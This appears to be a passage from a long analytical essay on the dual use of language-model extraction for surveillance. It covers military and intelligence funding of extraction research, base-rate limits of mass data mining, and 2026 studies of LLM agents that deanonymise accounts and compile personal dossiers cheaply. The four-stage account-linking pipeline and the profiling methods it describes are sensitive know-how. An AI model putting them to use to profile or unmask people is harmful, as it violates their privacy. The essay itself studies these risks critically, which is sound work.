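| An employer uses a redaction model to collect staff health details | No, both uses are civilian | Yes | Yes, if the employer means harm |
| Police use a health ministry's outbreak monitor to track protests | No, unless the police are military | Yes, if the tracking is harmful | Unclear, since the police may consider it justified |
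| Secret police search records that human-rights investigators extracted | Depends on the police force's status | Yes | Unclear, for the same reason |
| An intelligence analyst uses a tool made for intelligence analysts | Yes, if it also has civilian uses | Depends on the target | No, because this is the intended use |

The beneficial-and-harmful definition is the most useful one for extraction because it best covers the cases people fear. But it does not specify what makes tracking harmful, which is the question about justification in premise 4.

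### Who paid for extraction research

The intelligence analyst in the table is not a marginal case. The history of extraction is more mixed than the account implied by talk of misuse, in which researchers built it for science or business and security agencies later diverted it.

Medicine was an early application of information extraction. Grishman (2025), in *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction*, recalls that his colleague Naomi Sager at New York University wanted to extract medical information from patients' discharge summaries. The US Navy's research laboratory then brought the group its reports of equipment failures, which resembled patient records because both described a fault and its treatment. The Navy adapted the medical system to its own messages to learn about broken machinery on ships. The export-law definition would cover this transfer from civilian to military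 use, though few people would find it alarming.

From the late 1980s, government evaluations largely set the direction of research. According to Grishman and Sundheim (1996), in *Message Understanding Conference*, a Navy centre started the conferences to encourage the automated analysis of military messages. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, supported them. The first two used sanitised messages about naval sightings and engagements, and the second settled on precision and recall as the main measures. The conferences of 1991 and 1992 used reports of terrorism in Central and South America.

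Most teams at the 1993 conference needed six months to adapt their systems to its tasks. That December, DARPA called a meeting to set new goals, and one was "portability", the ability to retarget a system quickly to a different class of events. The funders had thus asked for easy transfer to new schemas, the property that Premise 2 concerns, three decades before GoLLIE.

The next series of evaluations, Automatic Content Extraction (ACE), began in 1999. Doddington, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *The Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) Program*, called it "technocentric", meaning it concentrated on core technology and set aside the applications that motivated the work. ACE's relation types included a person's residence, spouse, siblings, associates and membership of organisations. By 2005 its 33 event types included demonstrations, arrests, marriages and divorces. An investigator could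 build a useful file from these types, but they don't prove that ACE's designers intended that use. Grishman says the designers chose events that occurred often in a wide range of news.

DARPA presents a later programme, *Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas* (KAIROS), as a response to a national-security problem, the growing mass of unstructured information. Its researchers studied typical sequences of events, such as the stages of an attack. *The Future is not One-dimensional* (2021) used a KAIROS collection covering 82 kinds of complex event, from disease outbreaks to online shopping, and examined bomb attacks in detail. *Goal-Oriented Script Construction* (2021) trained a model on everyday instructions from the website wikiHow, then used it to work out the steps of roadside and car bombings. *Schema-Guided Event Graph Completion* (2022) tested a method on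 three datasets about bombings and one about pandemics.

The clearest statement of purpose comes from IARPA's *BETTER* programme, which ran from October 2019 to March 2023. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and it wanted to help their analysts find information faster. It asked for systems that would need little labelled English text and none in other languages. The teams included Brown University, Johns Hopkins University and the University of Southern California, where Jenkins and colleagues built their event search with the programme's support. In ODNI's *IARPA Launches “BETTER” Program to Improve Information Extraction for Analysts* (2019), the programme's manager compared the intended product to "a document recommender system that works across languages". The description suggests a tool for finding documents, but the system Jenkins and colleagues built can also search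 for events by the person who took part.

These programmes also supplied datasets to the wider field. Rubino and McKinnon (2022), in *The IARPA BETTER Program Abstract Task*, say that IARPA created its datasets partly to stimulate further research. Zubillaga and colleagues still used one of them in 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 28.0 on it without labelled examples. The dataset covers epidemics, protests, disasters, terrorism, corruption and migration. A university team that wants to help epidemiologists may therefore measure its progress on a task that an intelligence agency designed.

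Intelligence analysis was thus often an original purpose of extraction research. This weakens any definition of dual use that depends on a developer's innocent intent, because an agency that uses BETTER's results as planned is not repurposing them. The funding did not necessarily make the research harmful, however. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) observes that creators' intentions do not constrain how others use a tool. This also applies to military funders, whose data now helps people test models for public health.

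Critics of the funding see a closer tie. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) calls military funding of AI research "enlistment" in its subtitle, though one of its authors acknowledges that such funding partly supports his own work. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) linked more than 19,000 computer vision papers to the patents that cited them. Among papers cited by patents, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. They identified surveillance patents by indicator words, so the count includes some patents only because of their wording. They also read 200 papers and patents closely, and 90% of these described technology for extracting data about humans. They argue that such uses cannot be unforeseen, since they are written in the documents themselves. Nobody has published a comparable count for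 text extraction, where business and medical records may make the share lower.

### Whether the label guides any decision

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that "dual use" is an empty label, because spreadsheets, search engines and cameras also have beneficial and harmful uses. For example, one question in Kaffee and colleagues' checklist is whether companies or governments could use anything a researcher has made for surveillance. Anyone who releases a general-purpose extraction model has to answer yes, so the answer cannot separate a risky release from a harmless one. Kaffee and colleagues also cite the ethicist David Resnik's warning that a definition can be so broad that the risks become unmanageable.

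The objection is right that the dual-use label fails as a yes-or-no test, but it does not show that all general tools deserve the same treatment. They differ in how much they help a harmful user, how much effort or money misuse takes, and who is likely to misuse them. Parekh and colleagues' epidemic model and GLiNER2 could both support protest monitoring, but GLiNER2 is easier to misuse because it needs no new labelled sentences.

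Dual-use risk depends just as much on who is likely to use the model. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* points out that a skilled surveillance engineer is less likely to depend on a language model's help. A national intelligence agency that has funded extraction for decades gains little from one more free model, but a small employer or a provincial police force could gain a capacity it could not previously afford.

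The scale of use also changes the assessment, even when the same people use the same tool. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* contrasts the surveillance of suspected terrorists, which a mathematician might consider noble work, with the surveillance of an entire population. A developer cannot see that difference by assessing only the model, because it depends on whose messages somebody chooses to search.

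### Who should decide

Leins and colleagues asked who should judge whether language research is acceptable, and on what basis. The question arose because the conference had no rules under which reviewers could reject the prison-term paper on ethical grounds. The 2020 conference added such rules, but Leins and colleagues doubted that the field's main professional association should act as an ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to do so.

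The alternatives also have problems. Researchers know their models best, but the survey suggests that many do nothing about misuse. A company can study the risks before a full release, as OpenAI did over nine months with GPT-2, but that was voluntary, and most university groups lack the resources to do the same. Governments can compel people to comply, as the Dutch government did with Fouchier, but people may fear misuse by the government itself.

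Leins and colleagues suggested that every release of code or a model might come with a structured risk assessment and a plan for managing any risks it finds. If a system has one fixed schema, an assessor can see what it extracts, such as gene interactions or prison terms. A general-purpose model has no schema until a user writes one, perhaps years later, and the developer may never see it. The assessor would have to judge the model on its cost, accuracy and probable users. The person who writes the schema and chooses the messages knows the purpose, so a decision about a particular use has to involve that person or somebody with the power to inspect what that person does.

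## Mass data mining and the problem of rare targets

Mass data mining covers a whole population, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Retailers did this long before language models existed. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, describe a shop that studies its best customers, buys details such as home values and magazine subscriptions from a data broker, and mails advertisements to strangers who resemble those customers. Typically, more than nine in ten of the strangers buy nothing. Each wasted advertisement costs the shop perhaps a dollar and takes a moment of the recipient's time.

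Premise 3 is about whether such searches are affordable, but even an affordable search can be useless, depending largely on how rare its targets are.

### Starting from a person or from a pattern

Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, distinguish two kinds of search. A subject-based search starts from a known person and follows links to others. Their example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. American officials already suspected two of the 19 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, and al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego phone book. Several hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers, a credit card or a frequent-flyer number, so an investigator who began with those two could have reached others through ordinary records.

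A pattern-based search returns everyone who fits a given description, such as having taken flying lessons and then paid cash for a one-way ticket. These people may never have attracted suspicion before.

In his testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) objected that this division is too sharp. Officials may have to screen everyone who shares a frequent-flyer number with anybody before they can discover that a traveller shares one with a suspect. Following links can also quickly become a mass search. If each person has 100 contacts and none overlap, two steps from one suspect reach 10,000 people and three reach a million.

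Both kinds of search work best on data in rows and columns. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) observed that companies looking for fraud usually had data in this form, while information about terrorists was mostly free text, video and audio. Extraction removes much of that obstacle by turning letters, posts and transcripts into rows and columns. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an article on the American law and security site Just Security, points out that an analyst can also ask an LLM for everyone in the collection who shares a given characteristic. Starting from the sentence about Dr Keller, a subject-based search would gather everything that mentions her. A pattern-based search could look for every union member with measles, including people the analyst had never heard of.

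### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 DARPA launched Total Information Awareness, a research programme meant to find terrorists before they attacked. John Poindexter, who led the office that ran it, argued that people who plan an attack must carry out transactions and "will leave signatures in this information space". The programme's documents proposed connecting records such as visa applications, car rentals and purchases of chemicals. Analysts would look for suspicious patterns, then identify the people involved.

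Most people first learned about data mining in November 2002, when news of the programme broke, according to *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (Schneier, 2005). The columnist William Safire called it a "super-snoop's dream". According to the ACLU (2003), an American civil-liberties group, Congress responded in January 2003 by banning the programme's use against Americans. It also prohibited further work unless DARPA reported within 90 days on the programme's likely effectiveness and effect on privacy. DARPA produced a report in May and changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the programme's name, but Congress cut off funding later that year.

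The ban exempted certain foreign-intelligence tools, which Congress described in a classified annex. The National Research Council cites press reports that much of the research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, with new project names and often the same contracts. But work stopped on one of the safeguards, a "privacy appliance" that would have stood between the analyst and the data, released identities only to authorised users, and kept a permanent log of queries.

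### The case against searching for terrorists by pattern

Jonas and Harper gave two connected reasons why pattern-based searches would not find terrorists. First, there was nothing to learn a pattern from, because major terrorist attacks came every few years and differed in planning and execution, whereas companies build fraud models from thousands of known cases a year. Looking for unusual behaviour instead would not help, because innocent people often do unusual things and a terrorist can try to act normally. Second, searches without a reliable pattern would flood investigators with innocent suspects.

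The National Research Council's committee reached a similar conclusion two years later. It called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. But it saw value in searching for specific patterns that analysts had reason to consider threatening, as long as a match led only to further investigation and never by itself to an arrest or a loss of rights.

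The National Research Council committee compared data mining for terrorists with screening airport baggage. Passengers often pack forbidden items, so there are many examples, and an inspector can open a bag to check whether the machine was right. The committee knew of no comparable dataset of people correctly labelled as terrorists or non-terrorists. Without one, developers can investigate a sample of flagged people to count false alarms, but they can hardly tell how many terrorists the system missed.

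A general-purpose extraction model solves only part of this problem. It can search for a described type of event without labelled examples, and may recognise a message about buying fertiliser. But its user still has to know whether buying fertiliser predicts an attack, and has no better way than before to measure how many cases the model misses.

Taipale replied that analysts can learn from the more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and attendance at training camps. They can also ask experts to plan imaginary attacks based on what real groups teach their members. These are sensible sources of patterns, and extraction would make evidence of such activities easier to find in text. But most people who transfer money or start a business aren't preparing an attack, so the patterns would still match innocent people.

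### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose a population of 100 million contains 1,000 real targets, and a system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else.

True hits: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

False hits: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Precision: 990 / (990 + 100,000) ≈ 0.98%

Fewer than one in 100 flags is correct, even though the system is rarely wrong about any given person. Innocent people outnumber targets by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. The proportion of targets in the population is called the base rate.

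The assumed error rate is also optimistic, because it is a rate per person, while an extraction system processes individual messages. Someone who writes 1,000 messages a year gives it 1,000 chances to err. If it wrongly flagged one innocent message in 1,000, and the errors were independent, 63% of such people would receive at least one false flag within the year. Limiting that share to 0.1% would require an error rate of about one per million messages.

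Requiring several warning signs helps less than one might expect. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) contrasts such screening with searches of DNA databases, where chance matches are so rare that enlarging the database barely weakens the evidence from a match. When a search uses many loosely matching attributes, chance matches soon outnumber real ones. If ten signs each appeared in 5% of innocent people, independently of one another, a rule that flagged anyone with at least four would flag about 103,000 innocent people in 100 million. With 20 signs and the same threshold, it would flag 1.6 million. Adding a sign takes almost no effort with general-purpose extraction, so an operator could easily make a search worse while believing that more data had improved it.

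Taipale would instead judge the system by its "lift", or how much better it does than picking people at random. In the first example, about one in 102 flagged people is a target, compared with one in 100,000 people picked at random, a lift of nearly 1,000. He argued that any appreciable lift helps an agency allocate limited staff.

The same dispute applies to a real list made after the 2001 attacks. Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched for people in America with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He ended up with 1,200 supposed threats, of whom five were hijackers. Jonas and Harper point out that more than 99% of the list was wrong. Yet a random pick from 300 million people would have found one of the 19 hijackers about once in 16 million tries, so the list was some 66,000 times better than chance. But Asher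 made it when the hijackers and their methods were already known, so it is poor evidence that anyone could find the next attackers. Harper (2007), in written answers after the Senate hearing, put the burden of proof on those who say that data mining can do so.

Lift and precision also matter to different people. An agency may find a list useful when only one name in 240 is correct, but the other 239 people suffer from its mistakes.

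### Whether a second check is independent

One remedy is to check every flag again. If the second check keeps 95% of the true hits and only 1% of the false ones, about 940 real targets and 1,000 innocent people remain flagged. Precision rises from under 1% to about 48%, but 50 more targets are missed. If each investigation takes ten hours, the work falls from about 500 full-time years to ten.

The improvement depends on independence. The second check has to clear the people whom the first one got wrong as easily as it would clear anyone else. If both checks tend to make the same mistakes, more false hits survive:

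| Share of false hits that survive | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 48% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 1.8% |

Defenders of data mining have long relied on independence between models to reduce errors. In *Privacy, efficiency on the agenda*, a 2007 GCN interview, Taipale said that several independent models could quickly weed out false positives. But independence is hard to achieve, and critics have assumed it too. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, warned Congress that a system with 99.9% accuracy could wrongly identify up to three million Americans a year if it processed everyone monthly. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, replied that this figure might be ten times too high, because a system that misjudges someone in January will probably misjudge the same person in February.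 The same reasoning counts against treating a second run of the same model as new evidence.

A second LLM pass has this weakness even when it uses a different model, because both models read the same text. If a novelist writes to a friend about where to plant the bomb in chapter nine, both models may take the message literally. Goh and Mueller found that an LLM judging another LLM's extracted records was only moderately good at detecting errors. A judge that scored a whole record tended to overlook mistakes in some fields. Asking about each field separately worked better than scoring all fields in one call, but cost more. Their own product, which combines five calls with different instructions, detected errors better than the simple judges.

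Those tests concerned records that misstated a document. A second reading can catch a wrong date or name, but it cannot establish whether the writer was joking, lying or mistaken. A second LLM pass is therefore a reasonable defence against misreading, but it is not independent enough to justify the 1% in the example. A better check would use different evidence, such as a travel record or an interview. That costs more and exposes innocent people to the intrusion the check was meant to spare them. Jonas and Harper compare such follow-up to a biopsy after a false-positive medical test.

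Jensen and colleagues offered a more elaborate defence, objecting that critics imagined a system that treats people as unrelated, answers only yes or no, and searches once. Their alternative ranks people, takes account of connections between them, and seeks further data in stages. In their simulation, it was much more accurate and accessed less data in the later stages. They had DARPA funding for research on linked records, but they also cautioned that their model was extremely simple and meant only as an illustration. The simulation still counters the claim that false positives must always overwhelm a search. In real data, though, connections can mislead as well as help, because they also link a suspect to relatives and colleagues, most of whom may be innocent.

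### How errors multiply along a chain

The calculations so far start from records about people, and extraction can get those records wrong. Suppose that an employer wants to know which staff belong to a union. For the sentence about Dr Keller, a system has to recognise her as a person, connect her to the union, and match her to the right Anna Keller in the staff register. If it gets these steps right 90%, 80% and 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole record is right about 65% of the time:

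0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

The 80% for the relation is generous because small encoders score poorly on relations. If the errors are not independent, the result can range from 60%, when no two errors fall on the same record, to 80%, when the errors all fall on the same difficult records.

Goh and Mueller's results suggest that multiplying the accuracy of individual fields gives a fair first estimate of how many documents will be entirely correct, though it can be too pessimistic for long records. On financial news, GPT-5 got 94.9% of fields right. With seven fields per document and independent errors, 69% of documents should have been entirely correct, and 70% were. On the documents with 56 kinds of personal information, the same calculation predicts 30%, but GPT-5 managed 46%, so its errors were concentrated in fewer documents.

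The National Research Council's committee described record matching as surprisingly error-prone, because people share names, use nicknames, marry and move. A wrong match does more damage than a misread word because it can merge two people's files, so that everything known about one counts against the other. Linked data also tends to be only as accurate as its worst source, so adding a poor database to a good one can make the result less accurate.

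### A reported event is not a fact

Records can be false even when extraction is perfect. The warning from Jenkins and colleagues about people listed as agents of corruption applies to every kind of event, because their multilingual search system extracts events "reported in text, with no judgment about their validity". They ask that any use of the system display this warning prominently.

The system's confidence display could easily mislead a user about whether a reported event happened. A green light beside a search result means only that the text probably matches the query, for example that it describes a protest in Vietnam. A plainly worded false accusation might well get a green light when a vaguely worded true one gets yellow.

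Counting reports doesn't solve the problem either. If 50 websites copy one accusation, an extraction system can produce 50 records that look like corroboration. A government or business rival could exploit this by planting the accusation. To avoid being misled, a user would need to know where each report came from and whether the accused person denied it, as Thompson's lawyer did in Cunningham's example. Some schemas include a field for the source, but that field can't show whether the source was honest.

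A system that monitors private messages can also produce false suspects, even when it extracts every word correctly. The ACLU lists some of the people such a system would flag by mistake, including people who use alarming metaphors, writers discussing their stories and fans discussing film plots.

### Operators who can live with errors

These limits are good reasons to doubt that mass data mining will find terrorists, but much weaker reasons to think it harmless, because an operator may have aims that an inaccurate list still serves.

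One such aim is to generate leads. Taipale and the National Research Council's committee agree that a match should only prompt further inquiry, and on that condition many errors are tolerable. But the condition is hard to maintain. The committee warned that an inexperienced analyst may play safe by accepting the computer's answer. Just Security adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a real threat more than for acting on a false one. The ACLU considers that fear reasonable because a system that flags huge numbers of people will probably have flagged the next attacker, and everyone will then ask why nobody acted. Meanwhile, the people wrongly flagged may face extra questioning at a border, lose an immigration benefit or be put on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge. An agency that imposes such penalties without investigating also avoids the work of following up 100,000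 false hits, which would otherwise discourage it from running the search.

Intimidation requires even less accuracy. Weidinger and colleagues' concern about self-censorship applies to anyone who believes the state may be reading what they write, whether or not the state interprets it correctly. Wrongly flagging people could strengthen the effect, because they can't protect themselves by following the rules if the system often makes such mistakes.

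The base-rate problem mostly does not apply to broad political sorting, because political opponents are not rare. Suppose that 20 million of the 100 million people oppose the government, and that a mediocre system finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Of its 20 million flags, 16 million, or 80%, would be correct. In the terrorism example, less than 1% of the flags were correct, even though that system was far more accurate. The problem would return for rarer political targets, such as the organisers of one protest, but an operator could reduce it by narrowing the search to people who had posted about the protest.

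Governments have kept such lists even when compiling them was expensive. According to Just Security, a US Army programme during the Vietnam War used some 1,500 agents to watch civil-rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. An official with access to people's messages could now produce a first draft of such a list with far fewer staff, and might accept it even if a fifth of the names were wrong.

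## Building profiles of individuals from scattered text

A list of government opponents contains little about each person. Anyone who wants to question, blackmail or recruit a particular person needs a profile, and until recently a detailed one took a skilled investigator many hours. Few people were worth that expense, which gave most people a protection called practical obscurity. According to premise 3, cheap models remove this protection for whole populations. Three studies from 2026 measured what a profile now costs and how accurate it is. Their results support the premise much better for LLMs that can search the web than for models that only extract information.

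### Extraction, inference, linking and combination

Profiling involves extraction, inference, linking and combination. Extraction returns what a text states, and inference adds what the text only implies. For example, the sentence about Dr Keller and her union gives her title and places her at a clinic meeting, so she probably works there as a doctor, though she might be a visiting academic. Linking establishes that two records concern the same person. If an anonymous forum user complains about the same Tuesday meeting, a reader may suspect that Keller wrote the post. Researchers call linking a pseudonymous account or a redacted text to a real person deanonymisation. Combination puts everything in one file, where an employer can see that the union member and the anonymous critic are the same employee.

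*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal information into three tiers by how much work it takes to obtain. The first tier covers explicit details, such as an email address, that a search engine can find. The second covers facts that an LLM can infer from the context of a single source. The third covers conclusions that an agent (an LLM that uses tools such as web search and chooses its own next steps) assembles from several sources.

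Their example of the third tier is a student who posts a screenshot of a conference's email accepting the student's first paper, with the name hidden. Another post reveals the student's city. If that city has only one university and the conference publishes its list of papers and authors, an agent can work out who the student is, even though no single source links the account to a name.

In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) describe the legal difficulty with such chains. They call a privacy harm "compositional" when every step is lawful on its own, the harm needs every step, and the chain as a whole breaks the norms of the setting where the information began. The last condition draws on contextual integrity, the view that privacy depends on information staying within the norms of its setting. For example, a person confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at dinner,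 and another guest repeats it to the person's employer. Each conversation would seem unremarkable if reviewed alone. The paper's examples are constructed, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

### Inferring what a text does not state

Staab and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known early result on inference. They showed that LLMs can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

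In an example from Chen and colleagues' paper, a blogger complains about waiting at a junction to make a hook turn and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are a well-known feature of driving in Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990. An LLM can therefore guess that the writer is a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50. Each clue is weaker than it looks, though, because people also buy clothes for others and watch old series.

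A reader who knew Melbourne could make the same guesses. Lermen and colleagues, citing Staab and colleagues, point out that LLMs mainly make such guesses cheaper, so an LLM can make them about everyone who posts. They also cite AutoProfiler, a 2025 system in which four LLM agents together inferred personal attributes from pseudonymous users' posts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to assess whether those attributes identified the users.

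Inference errors are harder to catch than extraction errors. Anyone can check an extracted claim, such as that Keller belongs to a union, by rereading the sentence it came from, but when a model infers that an anonymous blogger is 47, the text contains nothing to check the age against.

### Linking an account to a person

It takes surprisingly few facts to single somebody out. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87% of the American population uniquely. The arithmetic makes this less mysterious. With about 40,000 zip codes, 29,000 birth dates for people under 80, and two genders, there are more than two billion combinations for a few hundred million people:

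40,000 × 29,000 × 2 ≈ 2.3 billion

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Both methods needed data in rows and columns, which LLMs can now produce from forum posts.

Lermen and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had put a link to their LinkedIn profile in their public biography. An LLM summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers. The researchers then gave the summary to an agent with web search and asked it to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others:

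Recall: 226 / 338 ≈ 67%

Precision: 226 / (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall ranged from 25% to 52% and precision from 72% to 90%.

That experiment does not isolate the contribution of extraction, because a search engine and an LLM did much of the work. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system without web search. Its task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the same people's Hacker News accounts, hidden among about 89,000. The system works in four stages:

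1. An LLM extracts identifying details from each person's text and writes a short profile.
2. A search compares the profiles by meaning and returns the 100 closest candidates.
3. LLMs reason about those candidates, choose the likeliest, and check it.
4. The system attaches a confidence score to the match, so that an operator can discard doubtful ones.

The comparison method adapts the Netflix method to professional details such as employers, schools and programming languages. The table shows the share of people each method found at a given required precision.

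| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Extraction, search and reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the old method found about one of the 987 people. Extraction and search found about 43, and adding reasoning raised that to about 445.

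The full system also remained fairly effective with more candidates. At 90% precision, its recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates, though nobody has tested that.

The more a person posts, the easier it is to link their writing across forums. In one test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films and tried to match each user's posts in a general film forum with their posts in more specialised ones. The system used only the films people had mentioned and their opinions of them. At 90% precision, it linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more films in both.

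### When most accounts have no match

Every person in those tests had an account waiting to be found. An investigator who starts with an anonymous post usually has no such assurance, because its author may not be in the pool of candidates at all. The base-rate problem that affects searches for terrorists then returns in a new form. Lermen and colleagues express it as follows:

precision = m × r / (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

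Here m is the share of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. Of those accounts, the system matches a share r to the right person and a share w to the wrong one. When the owner is not among the candidates, the system still names somebody for a share f of accounts. If m is small, the reliability of the system's matches depends mainly on f.

They estimated these rates from 5,000 Reddit users who had a match and 5,000 who had none. From the results, they calculated that the system could find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. They concluded that the method works in hard, realistic settings.

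A test on 5,000 accounts is too small to show that the system would keep its precision at 90% when matches are rare. If 100 of a million accounts had a match, the system would find nine of them. To keep its precision at 90%, it could name only one wrong person among the other 999,900, an error rate of about one in a million. Even if the system made no errors in 5,000 attempts, its true error rate could still be about six in 10,000, which would produce some 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become very variable when matches are rare.

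Deanonymisation is much more reliable when the searcher already has a short list of candidates. An employer who knows that one of 500 staff wrote an anonymous complaint starts with a small pool that certainly contains the author. A police force that wants to name everyone who ever criticised the government online has to search a large pool and can't be certain that it contains all the critics.

### Starting from a name

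Many people who want a profile already have a particular person in mind. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Zhejiang University in China, presented an agent that starts with only a person's full name and affiliation, which a stranger could find on a site such as Google Scholar. The agent searches public pages, filters out irrelevant material and reconciles conflicting evidence. They report that it built profiles with over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, for less than $3 each, and that it outperformed human analysts.

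The "over 90%" figure measures how many of the facts in a profile are correct, not how much of a person's life it covers. At that accuracy, a profile with 50 facts could still contain four false ones. People with an academic affiliation tend to have a public record of their work, so the same $3 might buy much less information about a retired bus driver.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December, contains the most direct comparison with professionals. The researchers' agent writes a dossier about a named person from sources anyone can query online. Three of the researchers, including Lermen and Paleka, also worked on the February study, so the two teams are not independent.

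In the first part of the study, the agent investigated about 140 consenting volunteers, 89 of whom read their full dossiers and answered questions about them. Antipov (2026) gives the main figures in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian press report on the study. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100. On average, the volunteers rated their dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10. About 80% found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to discover, and 27% considered the potential harm from disclosure high.

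One dossier gave dates for two overlapping relationships, and the volunteer confirmed that this exposed an affair. Another connected a volunteer to a father who was a colonel, although neither had ever written publicly about being related. The agent also worked out a home address that the volunteer believed was nowhere on the internet. Paleka and colleagues report that the agent went beyond web search, for example by inferring time zones from the records that programmers leave when they save changes to code.

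The volunteers estimated that a dossier represented a median of 30 hours of human work. That figure is rather uncertain, because most people don't know how long a private investigator takes to find a home address. The second part of the study avoids this problem by giving people and the agent the same task. The researchers hired three professional investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers' families, relationships and homes. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

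| Who answered | Average cost per person investigated | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent with a small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the professionals at about one-eighteenth of the cost and answered 15 questions that none of them could. But the test covered only seven volunteers, and the 88 questions about them were not independent, since a person with an unusual surname is easy to research on every question. The investigators also could not interview anyone or visit an address, so the comparison is good evidence about desk research but weak evidence about the rest of their work.

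### How a mostly accurate dossier misleads

Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. Yet when the researchers examined the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, only about 3% of the statements were false, and another 2% were uncertain. The two results are compatible because the dossiers are so long. If a dossier made 100 separate statements, each with a 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error would be about 95%:

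1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95

The agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused somebody of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation that the volunteer said could end a career. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, 13% of the false statements the researchers assessed could have caused serious harm.

A reader who checks ten statements and finds them all correct will be inclined to believe the rest. If 3% of the statements are wrong, ten random checks will find no error about three times in four. A false accusation can therefore be more credible in a dossier with many verifiable details than it would be alone.

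Researchers also have no common way to compare such systems. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 survey, found no open test that the field had adopted for agents that investigate people and organisations from public sources. It found only one system whose developers had measured how often the whole process produced invented claims. The accuracy figures from Chen and colleagues and from Paleka and colleagues should therefore not be ranked against each other.

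### From one profile to a population

The table shows the cost of one profile scaled to a million people and to a country of 100 million. The last row uses the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours and the investigators' average rate.

| Work done for each person | One person | One million people | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to identify an account (Lermen and colleagues) | $1–4 | $1–4 million | $100–400 million |
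| Short profile from a name (Chen and colleagues) | under $3 | under $3 million | under $300 million |
| 55% of intrusive questions answered (Paleka and colleagues) | $16 | $16 million | $1.6 billion |
| Full dossier by an agent (Paleka and colleagues) | about $100 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Same dossier by an investigator, 30 hours | $2,160 | $2.2 billion | $216 billion |

A wealthy government could afford a short profile of every resident. It would probably hesitate to spend $10 billion on full dossiers for everyone, but it could easily pay for a million of them. The work would also be fast, since a thousand agents working in parallel, at ten minutes per profile, would finish a million people in about a week.

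These sums cover only the cost of running the agents. The largest omission could be data access. Websites may block a thousand agents that search around the clock, and some useful databases charge for each query. Agents also can't find information that isn't online, whatever the budget, so a national programme would produce detailed profiles of some residents and almost empty ones of others. A government could fill the gaps from tax, health or telephone records, but then its legal powers would matter more than the price of the model.

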